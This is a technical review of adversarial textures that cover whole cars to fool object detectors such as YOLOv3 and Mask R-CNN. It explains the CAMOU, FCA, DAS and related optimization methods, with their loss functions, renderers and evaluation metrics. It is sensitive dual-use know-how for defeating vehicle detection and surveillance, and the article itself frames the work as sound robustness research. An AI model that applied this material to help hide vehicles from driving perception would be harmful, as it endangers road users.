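# Adversarial Car Textures and Full-Coverage Camouflage Against Object Detectors

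## Object detectors, adversarial textures and how success is measured

An adversarial texture is a surface color pattern designed to make a neural network make mistakes about the object it covers. Researchers compute such patterns for road signs, clothing and cars. Full-coverage camouflage is a pattern that covers the whole painted body of a car. Its usual target is an object detector, a network that finds cars, people and other things in a camera image, draws a box around each and labels it.

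In the simplest case, a camera on a pole films a road, and a detector draws a box marked "car" around every car in the frame. Then a car passes in a vinyl wrap of clashing blotches. Anybody watching the footage would notice it before any other vehicle, but the detector draws no "car" box around it, so software that counts traffic or looks for a particular car misses it. If the camera is instead behind the windshield of an automated car, the planning software may get no information about that obstacle. "Camouflage" is a slightly odd word for these patterns, since many of them hide nothing from people.

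### What a detector returns

A detector's raw output is a long list of candidate boxes. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes the format for YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that many of these studies attack. Each candidate has a center position, a width, a height, an objectness score for whether the box contains any object at all, and a probability for each of the 80 categories in COCO, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The confidence of a box is its objectness multiplied by the class probability, so an objectness of 0.98 and a "car" probability of 0.97 give a "car" box with a confidence of 0.95. YOLOv8, from 2023, has no separate objectness branch, according to *Student Classroom Behavior Recognition Based on Improved YOLOv8s* (2026), so an attack that works by lowering objectness has no such score to lower in that detector.

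Most candidate boxes are useless, so the software discards every box whose confidence falls below a threshold. Whoever installs the detector chooses the threshold, and choices vary. *APRICOT* (2019), a study of printed patches, used 0.30 because it was the standard setting in a widely used TensorFlow toolkit. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, cite a video system that keeps only boxes above 0.8. With the same network and image, a car detected with confidence 0.55 would be kept at the first threshold and discarded at the second.

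A texture can succeed either by leaving no box above the threshold on the car or by leaving a box with the wrong label. Wang and colleagues saw both outcomes and count both as success. The difference may matter little to someone searching footage for cars, but it probably matters for a vehicle approaching from behind, because a car labelled "truck" is still detected as something to brake for.

A detector can also fail by putting the box in the wrong place. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, counted missing and misplaced boxes separately for patches that they added digitally to pictures of people. One detector, GDINO-Tiny, failed about as often on its ordinary test images (63.6%) as on street images from a moving vehicle (62.1%). On the ordinary images the most common failure was a missing box, at 49.4%. On the street images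 that fell to 8.8%, and nearly all the other failures were misplaced boxes. A single success rate would have hidden this difference, and a confident box in the wrong place gives later software no warning of the error.

### From a patch to the whole body

Early physical attacks used patches, which are small printed patterns fixed to something roughly flat, such as a stop sign or a person's chest. Cameras can view a car from the front, back, sides or above, and no flat patch faces all of these directions. A one-meter-wide patch on a door, seen from 75 degrees off the perpendicular, looks only about a quarter as wide as it does head-on from the same distance, and it can't be seen at all from the other side of the car. A pedestrian or a parked van in front of the door can also hide it.

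The clearest evidence that coverage matters comes from comparing partial and full versions of the same attack. Wang and colleagues took an earlier attack, Dual Attention Suppression (DAS), which paints only the roof, hood and doors, and extended it to the whole body. They printed both versions, stuck them on a toy car and took 144 photographs of each from eight directions. The detector Faster R-CNN correctly detected the car in 65.28% of the photographs with the partial version and 43.06% with the full version. Two other detectors also did worse against full coverage, while YOLOv5 fell only from 100% to 94.44%. Even the full version leaves the glass, tires and lights unpainted.

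Covering more of the car does not always make an attack more effective. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested patches and full-coverage camouflage on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 in simulated towns and found camouflage less effective than a patch, though stealthier. By contrast, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, tested a published patch on a system that merges six cameras and found that it had about the same effect as ordinary paint. However, they did not re-optimize the patch for their set-up, which put it at some disadvantage. Full coverage reliably keeps some of the pattern in view from any angle, but the pattern has to work on a curved surface. Later methods therefore rely on differentiable renderers (programs that compute how each image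 pixel changes with each texture pixel) and on UV maps, which tie points on a 3D model to points on a flat texture image.

### Optimizing over many views

Having the pattern in view is no help if it works from only one angle. Ordinary adversarial images are fragile in just this way: a small rotation or a change of light often undoes them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the changes of view inside the optimization, a technique they named expectation over transformation, or EOT. Instead of looking for a pattern that fools the network in one picture, the program looks for one that does best on average over many random viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions. For a car the objective, in the form that Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, use, is in essence:

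$$\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,L\big(F(R(T,c)),\,y\big)\,\big]$$

Here *T* is the texture and *c* is one viewing condition (camera pitch, direction, distance and lighting), drawn at random from a range *C*. The renderer *R* produces a picture of the car with texture *T* under that condition, against a background. *F* is the detector and *y* is the correct answer. The loss *L* is high when the detector identifies the car correctly. Lou and colleagues take the predicted box that best overlaps the real car and use its confidence for the correct class as the loss.

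Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the program estimates it. It samples a few conditions, renders the car under each, runs the detector and adds up the losses. Then it works backward through the detector and renderer to find how each texture pixel should change to lower the total loss, changes the texture slightly, and samples new conditions. Lou and colleagues repeat this 20,000 times with eight images at a time.

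Athalye and colleagues used physical objects to fool image classifiers, which label a whole picture and draw no boxes. They 3D-printed a turtle whose coloring they had optimized toward the label "rifle", and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labeled it "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, something else wrong in 16%, and a kind of turtle in 2%. A baseball optimized toward "espresso" received that label in 59% of its photographs and a correct label in 10%. They also found that fooling a classifier under a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change to the object. Car camouflage mostly avoids this trade-off because it replaces the paint outright and doesn't try to be subtle.

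The weak point of EOT is that it optimizes an average over views, which can hide failures from a few of them. Suppose one texture brings the car's confidence down to 0.10 from nine directions but leaves it at 0.95 from the tenth, while another gives 0.25 from all ten. The first has the lower mean, 0.185, so optimization favors it. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector still finds the first car from one direction and never finds the second. Lou and colleagues found this kind of uneven performance in practice. They mapped where three EOT-based textures failed, by camera direction and pitch, and the failures fell in similar regions for all three. They attribute the failures to the car's shape and its unpainted parts, and their remedy is to sample the difficult views more often.

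### Who the attacker is and what the attacker knows

Studies of these attacks make fairly uniform assumptions, which Lyu and colleagues spell out. The attacker computes the pattern in simulation, prints it and puts it on the car, and can adjust nothing afterward. The attacker also cannot change the camera, the training data or the network's weights. In the terms Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) use in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, this is a physical attack, because it changes the object and not the image file, and an evasion attack, because it leaves the trained network as it is.

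Studies differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. A white-box attacker has the network's structure and weights, and so can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker has neither. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, distinguish black-box attackers who can query the network for scores, those who can query it only for labels, and those who optimize against another network and hope that the result transfers. Nearly all gradient-based car camouflage relies on transfer. Researchers optimize the camouflage against a surrogate detector, whose internals they have, and then test it on unseen detectors that played no part in the optimization. Wang and colleagues used YOLOv3 as the surrogate and YOLOv5, SSD, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN as the unseen detectors.

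This "black box" is easier than the term suggests for two reasons. The unseen detectors in that study, like those Lou and colleagues chose for their main comparison, are public models trained on the same COCO photographs as the surrogate, whereas a manufacturer's own detector is trained on private driving footage. The surrogate is also old. *R-PGA* still optimizes against YOLOv3 in 2026, while *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) surveys a family that has reached YOLO27.

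Research on adversarial car textures has two intended uses. One is to make automated driving safer by finding a detector's failures before they cause accidents, and the other is to evade surveillance. Wang and colleagues, most of them at a defense institute of the Chinese Academy of Military Science, say they chose cars because real-time vehicle surveillance is so common. A driver has an obvious reason to evade surveillance, but hiding a car from detectors in the traffic behind it mostly endangers its own driver. The driving scenario makes more sense as a stress test, or as an attack that uses a parked car as a trap.

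### IoU, average precision and attack success rate

All the usual measures depend on whether a predicted box is in the right place. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 200 pixels wide and the same height, and the predicted box is 50 pixels too far to the right, they share 150 pixels of width and together cover 250, so the IoU is 0.6. If it is 80 pixels too far, the IoU is 120/280, or 0.43. The usual cutoff is 0.5, so the first prediction counts as a detection and the second as both a miss and a false alarm.

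Average precision at that cutoff, AP@0.5, summarizes a detector's performance over a whole set of images. The evaluator sorts all the "car" boxes by confidence and goes down the list, calculating precision (P), the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall (R), the share of real cars found so far. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives AP as the sum of (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ, which weights each gain in recall by the precision at that point. AP runs from 0 to 1, and a successful texture lowers it. Attack success rate, a more intuitive measure, is the share of images in which the detector misses or mislabels the textured car, counting only those in which it found the same car in plain paint.

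Attack success rate and AP can disagree badly. Suppose ten photographs each show one car. In plain paint, every car gets a well-placed "car" box with confidence 0.95. With the adversarial texture, every car gets the same box at 0.55. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector still finds all ten cars, so the attack success rate is 0%. At 0.75 it finds none, and the rate is 100%. AP@0.5 does not use a confidence threshold. If those ten are the only "car" boxes, AP is 1.00 both before and after, because every box is correct. Oksuz and colleagues point out that AP depends on the order of the boxes, so setting every confidence to 0.01 would leave it unchanged as long as the order was preserved.

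If the detector also draws ten false "car" boxes on the scenery, each with a confidence of 0.60, AP does not change when the real cars score 0.95. When the real cars score 0.55, AP falls to 0.33, or to 0.50 with the smoothing that COCO's scoring applies.

| Texture lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 | AP@0.5 with texture | Success rate, threshold 0.5 | Success rate, threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
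| No false "car" boxes | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Ten false "car" boxes at 0.60 | 0.33 | 0% | 100% |

Average precision (AP) is useful for ranking textures on one set of images, but judging whether a given camera will miss the car requires the success rate at that camera's confidence threshold.

Definitions of attack success also vary. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 23 attacks and 48 detectors, computes success rate as one minus the ratio of the score under attack to the clean score. Lou and colleagues report that their texture takes YOLOv3's AP@0.5 from 0.5251 to 0.0227, which is a success rate of 96% by that formula. However, YOLOv3 already performed poorly on the unpainted car, on a test set that included views from directly overhead. Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 87.67% against YOLOv5 and a "P@0.5", the percentage of cars correctly detected,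 of 32.07%. Since YOLOv5 detected 92.07% of the plain cars, that success rate should leave at most about 19% detected. The two figures are consistent only if the tests used different images or settings.

*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) does not use success rate because detectors can miss an object even without an attack, as happened in 14 of the 100 simulated set-ups the team sampled. They also tested a car in a random pattern, a control that deserves wider use. At night in their simulator, the random pattern alone lowered one detector's score from 1.00 to 0.00, so a low score for an optimized texture there is not evidence that the optimization had any effect. Liang and colleagues use a similar control for patches, counting only images in which the model still finds the person behind a plain gray square.

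### Kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators, mainly the open-source CARLA. Lian and colleagues explain that a simulator makes it easy to photograph two paint jobs under identical sun, shadow and camera angle, which is nearly impossible outdoors. A simulator test can therefore show that the texture, rather than the weather, caused a change in detection, but not that ink and a real lens will reproduce the colors. Tests on unseen detectors address whether the pattern exploits something that detectors have in common or only the quirks of the surrogate.

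Photographing printed patterns on toy cars tests them with real ink, light and lenses. Lou and colleagues used a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. At that scale the camera is close and the stickers are small, so the results are weak evidence about weathered vinyl at forty meters. Trials on full-size cars would give stronger evidence, but they are rare. Lyu and colleagues ran one on an Audi, with 150 samples for each paint job. The last kind of test uses a complete perception system, which combines frames over time and often several cameras or other sensors. It helps show whether a missing box changes what the vehicle does, since a tracker that has followed a car for two seconds may keep following it through several frames in which the detector returns nothing.

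## Pattern search by querying a simulator

Optimizing a texture over many views is simplest when gradients can be computed from the detector's score, back through the renderer, to every pixel of paint. Photorealistic game engines do not provide these gradients. Unreal Engine, which several driving simulators use, applies many lighting, shadow and reflection steps to a painted car and outputs a finished image, without calculating how that image would change if one patch of paint were slightly redder. The first researchers to camouflage whole cars therefore worked by trial and error. They painted a simulated car, photographed it, ran the detector, and used the score to change the pattern. This is a query-based black-box attack, which requires scores from many runs of the detector.

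### The clone network

The best-known version is *CAMOU*, which Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019. Zhang reprinted the study as a chapter of a doctoral dissertation, *Learning Transferable Representations for Visual Recognition* (2020), and most of the detail below comes from that chapter.

To get around the missing gradient, the team trained a small "clone" network to predict the detector's score for the car from a pattern and a scene. They treated the simulator and detector as a single black box because the attack needs only the score, not the rendered image. They had considered training a network to imitate the renderer, but judged this too hard because the best image-generating networks of the time could draw only simple 3D objects without backgrounds.

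The clone's inputs are the pattern (16 × 16 pixels), the background of the scene (64 × 64) and the car cut out of the scene (64 × 64). A few convolution and pooling layers reduce them to one predicted score between 0 and 1. Unlike the game engine, the clone is differentiable, so gradient descent can improve a pattern against it.

The difficulty is that a clone trained on random patterns is accurate only for patterns that resemble them, and a good adversarial pattern probably doesn't. CAMOU deals with this by alternating two steps. Write *c* for a pattern, *t* for one scene (a location and a camera), *s* for the score that the real detector gave, and *V*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*, *t*) for the clone's prediction, where θ stands for the clone's weights. Then the program repeats two minimizations:

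$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big(\operatorname{mean}_{\,c\in C,\ t\in T}\, H\big[s,\,V_\theta(c,t)\big]\Big)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

$$\min_{c}\ \operatorname{mean}_{\,t\in T}\, H\big[0,\,V_\theta(c,t)\big]$$

where *C* is the set of patterns tried so far, *T* is the set of training scenes, and *H*[*p*, *q*] = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*) is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predicting *q* when the answer is *p*. The top line fits the clone to every score collected so far. The bottom line freezes the clone and looks for the pattern whose predicted scores are closest to zero. The program then paints that pattern on the simulated car, collects the real scores, adds them to the training data with ten times the weight of older samples, and starts again. At the end it keeps whichever pattern had the lowest real score on average.

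The cross-entropy is also useful because it penalizes a single confident detection heavily: with a target of zero, it reduces to −log(1 − *q*). Of the two textures compared earlier, the one that failed badly from a single direction had the lower plain average, but the one that scored 0.25 from all ten directions has the lower cross-entropy, at 0.29 against 0.39. The benefit was only partial, because the final pattern was chosen by plain average.

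The alternation was essential. Zhang first trained the clone on 800 random patterns, and the patterns it then produced were no better than random ones. Scores began to fall only after Zhang added these failed patterns to the training data. The best pattern came at the 296th of 300 simulator evaluations, each of which took 15 to 20 seconds.

### How fine the pattern should be

The team also used the 800 random patterns to choose a resolution. The patterns were mosaics of colored squares, with 100 at each of eight resolutions from 2 × 2 to 256 × 256. Half of them used only the extreme values of each color channel, because strong contrast had seemed to work better. Mosaics finer than 16 × 16 did not hide the Camry any better, so the team used that resolution from then on.

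Zhang suggests that fine detail disappears at a distance, and rough arithmetic supports this. The cameras stood 5.5 to 21 meters from the car and took pictures 720 pixels wide. With a 90-degree lens, a picture taken from 21 meters spans 42 meters, or about 17 pixels per meter. If one copy of a 16 × 16 mosaic covers a meter of bodywork, each square is then about one pixel wide, and any finer detail blurs into an average color. From 5.5 meters, the same square is about four pixels wide.

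The comparison used only random patterns, so an optimized pattern might still benefit from more detail. But a 16 × 16 mosaic has 768 color values to optimize, which is manageable for a method that gets one score per image.

### Two cars, two detectors, two landscapes

The team attacked Mask R-CNN, then among the strongest public detectors, and YOLOv3-SPP. Both were pretrained on the COCO photographs. One simulated car was a detailed model of a 2015 Toyota Camry, a harder target because Toyota sedans appear repeatedly in COCO. The other was a generic SUV from AirSim, an open-source simulator that runs on Unreal Engine. The pattern covered only the parts an owner may legally paint, so the windows, tires, grille and lights were unchanged.

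Training placed the cars at 18 places in a virtual city modeled on downtown Manhattan, with eight cameras around each place. Testing used 18 other places in the same city. Later tests used a mountain road with snow, forest and a lake, a setting not used in the optimization.

The study used two baselines, the average result over six common car colors and the random mosaics, which it calls "random camouflage." It did not test military camouflage. The measure is P@0.5, the percentage of pictures in which the detector finds the car.

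| Test (P@0.5, %) | Plain colors | Random mosaics | Learned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camry, city, Mask R-CNN | 77.57 | 71.42 | 52.17 |
| SUV, city, Mask R-CNN | 89.22 | 84.79 | 50.36 |
| Camry, mountains, Mask R-CNN | 82.04 | 77.11 | 43.26 |
| Camry, city, 16 new camera positions, Mask R-CNN | 86.16 | 84.61 | 73.14 |
| Camry, city, YOLOv3-SPP, pattern learned against YOLOv3-SPP | 78.50 | 73.92 | 69.56 |
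| Camry, city, YOLOv3-SPP, pattern learned against Mask R-CNN | 78.50 | 73.92 | 65.21 |

The camouflage had a fairly large effect on Mask R-CNN, which detected the plain Camry in 78% of test pictures and the camouflaged one in 52%. Random mosaics lowered detection by only about 6 points, so most of the drop came from the optimization rather than from the car's unusual appearance. Mask R-CNN handled the random mosaics well, which also eases the concern that detectors trained on photographs might fail on anything unusual in a game engine. Buildings and other objects hid the car from a few cameras, so some of the missed plain cars may have been completely out of sight.

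The pattern worked better in the mountains than in the city, although it was learned without any mountain scenes. Mask R-CNN still detected a gray Camry that nearly matched the barren background, but it often missed a car with the learned pattern, which stood out sharply. These patterns therefore do not fool a detector by blending in.

Sometimes Mask R-CNN proposed no box for the car, or a box around only part of it. Other times it drew a good box but labeled it "kite", "cake", "truck" or "potted plant". In one picture it split the car between a "boat" and a "car". Zhang also mapped which pixels most affected the score in the pictures where detection had at least partly succeeded. These lay mainly on the roof, hood and trunk, and on the windows, which weren't painted. From the side, the painted panels mattered little, which may be why side views were harder to attack.

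The learned pattern was considerably less effective from new camera positions, though Zhang calls the loss slight. Relative to plain colors, it cut detections by 33% from the training positions and by 15% from the 16 new ones. The 15% reduction is still well outside the spread among random mosaics, whose standard deviation was about one point. The loss suggests that eight cameras per location were too few to represent every angle.

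### Signs that the search stopped short

Two results show that CAMOU did not always find the best pattern. The pattern learned against Mask R-CNN hid the Camry from YOLOv3-SPP better than the pattern learned against YOLOv3-SPP (65.21% detected versus 69.56%), which improved on random mosaics by only about four points. The Camry was also detected in fewer test pictures with the pattern learned on the SUV (47.44%) than with its own (52.17%). Zhang attributes this to the SUV's more generic shape, which may have made the optimization less likely to settle in a poor local minimum.

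This is a more general weakness, since the score surface is rough. On a smooth bowl-shaped surface, the average of two patterns would score no higher than the average of their two scores. The team tested this on 1,000 pairs of random patterns, and half of them failed. The renderer also adds noise because it samples light paths at random. The same pattern in the same scenes gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.008, so the team measured everything five times to reduce the noise.

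Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), from the same university, criticize the clone approach in *CCA*. They argue that joint training easily gets stuck because the clone and the pattern depend on each other, and that a clone that predicts one fixed score misrepresents a simulator whose output varies.

### Enlarge-and-Repeat and discrete search

*Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2020) attacks detectors in CARLA without a clone. One part of its method shrinks the search space, and the other searches it.

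Enlarge-and-Repeat reduces the number of values the search has to set. It enlarges each cell of a small mosaic into a block of identical pixels, then repeats the enlarged tile until it fills the car's texture. Choosing every pixel freely in a 2,048 × 2,048 texture would mean setting about 12.6 million color values. If the mosaic is 16 × 16 and each cell becomes an 8 × 8 block, the tile is 128 pixels wide, 256 copies fill the texture, and the search has 768 values to set.

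The two operations conflict because, for a fixed texture, larger blocks mean fewer copies. Large blocks stay visible at a distance, which is also why CAMOU's resolution was limited. Many copies make it likely that at least one whole tile faces the camera, even when another vehicle hides half the car. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, 2023) rebuilt both this method and CAMOU to compare them with newer textures, and took 16 × 16 as the best original setting.

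Discrete search then replaces gradient descent. The program compares the scores of distinct candidate mosaics and builds on the better ones. This is practical when the renderer's internals are inaccessible, because the search relies only on the ranking of a few measured scores and needs no second network that could introduce errors. Wu and colleagues report that mosaics made this way, without access to the detector's weights, were effective in CARLA.

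A repeated pattern that covers the whole body also has the advantage of not being tied to one car's panels. CAMOU gave an early sign that such patterns could transfer between cars, because the SUV's and the Camry's patterns each still hid the other car when swapped. Later work moved away from the search methods but kept the idea and refined it into world-aligned textures.

### Camouflage that hides the neighbors

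Hu and colleagues used the same kind of simulator for their Contextual Camouflage Attack, which paints one car to hide the other, unpainted cars in the picture. The painted car was again a modeled 2015 Camry with a 16 × 16 pattern. They placed it at 36 city locations, half for training and half for testing, with 20 camera orientations at each.

Instead of a clone, they used an evolution strategy. The program draws a cloud of slightly different patterns around the current one, renders and scores them all, and shifts the current pattern toward the variants that lowered the neighbors' scores. Formally, this estimates a gradient from samples:

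$$\nabla_c \approx \frac{1}{\lambda\,|T|\,\sigma^2}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda}\beta_k\,H\big[0,\,S_t(\zeta_k)\big]\,(\zeta_k-c)$$

Here ζ<sub>k</sub> is one of λ variants, σ is the spread of the variants, *S*<sub>t</sub> is the average score of the unpainted cars in scene *t*, and β<sub>k</sub> is the variant's score relative to the others. Renderer noise does less harm in this search because it averages out over the variants.

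The learned pattern barely reduced detection of the unpainted cars. On the test locations, YOLOv3-SPP detected them in 63.23% of cases beside a plainly painted Camry, 61.77% beside a random mosaic and 60.48% beside the learned pattern. The corresponding rates were 48.19%, 47.87% and 46.71% for Mask R-CNN, and 46.31%, 46.39% and 45.42% for FCOS. The random baseline was an average of only five patterns, with no reported spread. The learned pattern lowered detection by about one point more than this baseline, which is comparable to the variation among random mosaics in CAMOU, so these results are at best weak evidence that a painted car can hide its neighbors.

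### The price of one number per picture

Of these experiments, CAMOU has the best-supported result. One repeated pattern made a simulated car harder to detect from many angles, in places it had not been optimized for, and finding it required no knowledge of the detector's internals. However, the detector still found the Camry in about half of the city test pictures. A search gets only one score for each picture it tests, while a gradient shows how to change every visible texture pixel to improve the attack. This is the main reason searched patterns were weaker than the gradient-made textures that later studies compared directly with CAMOU and Enlarge-and-Repeat.

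No one tested these patterns outside the simulator. Zhang cites cost and time, and Hu and colleagues left real-world tests for later work. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that the CAMOU team never printed the texture or put it on a vehicle, and predicts that fabrication will get easier as simulated images improve. A more immediate obstacle was that CAMOU's objective did not restrict colors to those a printer can reproduce. Earlier work on printed adversarial eyeglasses, described in the same survey, had already added a penalty for unprintable colors, though.

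## Gradient optimization through a mesh renderer

Gradient-based methods replace the game engine with a differentiable renderer, which can pass gradients from the image back to the texture. *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020) describes an open-source library whose renderer also computes gradients for the camera, shapes, materials and lights.

The car is a mesh, a shell of small triangles. A rasterizer works out which triangle each image pixel shows, and a shader computes the pixel's color. *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) explains why the rasterizer blocks gradients. When a corner of a triangle moves slightly, a pixel keeps its color until the triangle's edge crosses the pixel's center, and then the color changes abruptly. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so no error signal passes back through the rasterizer. Their renderer draws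 the ordinary image but treats the abrupt change as a gradual one on the backward pass.

Camouflage repaints the car without reshaping it, so the attacker only needs gradients with respect to the texture. With the shape and camera fixed, each image pixel shows the same triangle, and its color is a weighted sum of a few texture pixels. Athalye and colleagues used this for their 3D-printed turtle. They wrote the rendered image as *Mx* + *b*, where *x* is the texture, *M* holds the weight of each texture pixel in each image pixel, and *b* is everything that does not depend on the texture. Their renderer recomputes *M* and *b* for every new pose.

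### From the detector's score to one texture pixel

The shares in *M* come from the UV map, which gives every corner of every triangle a position (*u*, *v*) in a flat texture image. A designer makes the map by cutting the car's surface along seams and flattening it like a cardboard box. Suppose a triangle's corners lie at (0.20, 0.40), (0.24, 0.40) and (0.20, 0.48), and a pixel in the rendered image shows a point on the triangle with weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for those corners. The weighted average is (0.21, 0.42). In a texture 1,000 pixels wide and high, the renderer looks up column 210, row 420, and blends the texture pixels around that point.

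The error signal travels the same route in reverse. For texture pixel *k*, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T_k}=\sum_{p}\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_p}\;m_p\;M_{pk}$$

where *L* is the loss, *I<sub>p</sub>* is image pixel *p*, and *m<sub>p</sub>* is 1 if that pixel belongs to the car and 0 if it belongs to the background. Ordinary backpropagation through the detector supplies the first factor, and the renderer supplies the last. A texture pixel that no image pixel samples has a gradient of zero. *UNDREAM* (2025), which links a differentiable renderer to Unreal Engine, illustrates the result: after optimization, only the parts of the texture that the camera could see had changed much.

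In a side view, the red value of a texture pixel on the front fender might contribute to one image pixel with a weight of 0.6 and to the next with a weight of 0.3. If the detector's gradients at those two image pixels are 0.20 and 0.10, more red would make the car easier to detect. The texture pixel's gradient is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.15, so the program should reduce the red. In a front view, the same texture pixel might contribute to one image pixel with a weight of 0.4. If the detector's gradient there is −0.30, the texture pixel's gradient is 0.4 × (−0.30) = −0.12, so the program should add red.

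Expectation over transformation averages the side-view and front-view gradients, which leaves 0.015. The red value drops a tenth as much as it would with the side view alone, and the car becomes slightly easier to detect from the front. The optimization can still make progress if changes to other texture pixels reduce detection in both views, but where views overlap a lot, much of the gradient cancels.

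A UV map is specific to one mesh. Phute and colleagues distinguish two layouts for the same Audi e-tron, CARLA's and the one earlier teams used for their published textures, so even a texture made for the right car may need converting. The renderer by Kato and colleagues avoids a shared layout by giving each triangle its own small texture, which is convenient for optimization but awkward for printing. Li, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, point out that attackers who used this renderer had to cut their stickers out of rendered pictures of the car, which distorts the pattern on curved panels.

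### The Full-coverage Camouflage Attack

The Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA), which Wang, Jiang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2022, optimizes the texture of the whole painted body against YOLOv3. It uses the mesh renderer by Kato and colleagues and CARLA pictures from *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021). That team placed a simulated car at 155 random points and took 100 pictures at each, from eight directions and four distances. Of the 15,500 pictures, 12,500 are for training and 3,000 for testing. The cameras all looked well down on the car, at pitches of 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° and 90°, so the pictures resemble views from surveillance cameras more than views from another vehicle.

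For each training picture, a segmentation network called U2-Net finds the outline of the car and produces a mask. The renderer draws the car with the current texture from the saved camera position, and the program combines the two:

$$I_{adv}=m\cdot O+(1-m)\cdot I$$

*O* is the rendered car, *I* is the CARLA picture and *m* is the mask. The rendered car replaces the original one exactly, while the road and buildings stay the same. The earlier team added the rendered pixel values to those of the picture, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues blame this for poor convergence.

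The pasted picture goes to YOLOv3, which predicts boxes at three scales. The loss has four terms:

$$L=0.05\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathrm{IoU}(b_i,b_{gt})+1.0\,L_{obj}+0.5\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i(\text{car})+1.0\,L_{smooth}$$

The box term is the overlap between each predicted box *b<sub>i</sub>* and the true box *b<sub>gt</sub>*. The next two terms are the objectness score and the "car" probability. Attacking both is useful because confidence is their product. If they start at 0.98 and 0.97, lowering either one to 0.6 leaves the confidence above 0.5, but lowering both to 0.6 reduces it to 0.36.

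The smoothness term sums the squared differences between neighboring pixels, which discourages speckle. The first three weights are YOLOv3's training defaults, and the team found that changing the weights made little difference.

The reasoning behind the box term is a little doubtful. Wang, Jiang and colleagues expect the detector to filter out a box that overlaps too little with the true one, but a detector in use has no true box to compare against. Researchers score a box pushed off the car as a miss, but the software using the detector still receives a "car" box nearby.

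Training uses the usual expectation over transformation loop, except that the views come from the saved pictures. The texture starts as random noise, and the Adam optimizer updates it after each small batch at a learning rate of 0.01, over five passes through the 12,500 pictures.

The team also optimized textures with single loss terms and measured the attack success rate. Against YOLOv5, the box term reached 90.96%, the class term 82.83% and the objectness term 46.16%. The box term was much less effective against Faster R-CNN, reaching 55.84%, compared with 73.54% for the three terms together. Adding smoothness lowered the rate by about one percentage point on each detector.

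### Results on pasted images

FCA's own tables leave out YOLOv3, the detector it was optimized against, and give results for four other detectors.

| Texture (P@0.5, %) | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 92.07 | 86.04 | 81.54 | 89.24 |
| DAS on roof, hood and doors | 72.58 | 62.11 | 65.81 | 70.21 |
| DAS on the whole body | 60.52 | 51.43 | 49.93 | 52.07 |
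| FCA | 32.07 | 34.00 | 28.67 | 30.80 |

Li and colleagues report the YOLOv3 figures, using the same CARLA images and pasting the textures in the same way. FCA lowered the detector's AP@0.5 from 0.898 to 0.265. Random noise lowered it to 0.672, so any busy pattern would achieve roughly a third of FCA's effect. The four-detector comparison has no random-noise control.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues also rendered 4,320 cars on plain backgrounds at several distances. Against YOLOv5, the success rate was 100% in nearly every group at the two closest distances, fell to 68.6% in the worst group at distance 10, and returned to 100% in most groups at distance 20. The success rate counts only cars that the detector found when they were unpainted. Each group has 90 pictures, but one success rate at distance 15 is 80.85%, which can only be 38 out of 47, so the detector must have missed nearly half of the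 unpainted cars in that group. It probably missed even more at distance 20, which makes the recovery there less impressive than it looks.

### Attacking attention instead of boxes

Dual Attention Suppression (DAS), published at the CVPR conference in 2021, has a loss that does not mention boxes at all. Wang, Liu and colleagues start from the idea that different networks look at similar parts of an object, so a texture that draws attention off the car should fool many of them. They compute an attention map, which scores how much each region of the image contributes to the "car" prediction, using a classifier or the YOLOv4 backbone. The program finds the connected hot regions in the map and minimizes

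$$L_d=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{G_k}{N-N_k}$$

where *K* is the number of regions, *G<sub>k</sub>* is the total attention in region *k*, *N<sub>k</sub>* is its size in pixels, and *N* is the size of the whole map. In a 100-pixel map, a single region of 20 pixels with a total attention of 16 gives 16/80 = 0.20. Two separate regions of 5 pixels, each with a total of 2.5, give about 0.026. The loss falls as the hot regions break up, shrink and cool.

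DAS textures are also designed to look harmless to people. The texture starts from a seed image, such as a smiley-face sticker, and a second loss term penalizes changes to it. With the chosen weight, changes on the sticker's edges are penalized 81 times as heavily as the same changes elsewhere, which keeps the shape recognizable. In a survey of 106 people, 60.4% called the result natural-looking, compared with 39.6% for the CAMOU mosaic.

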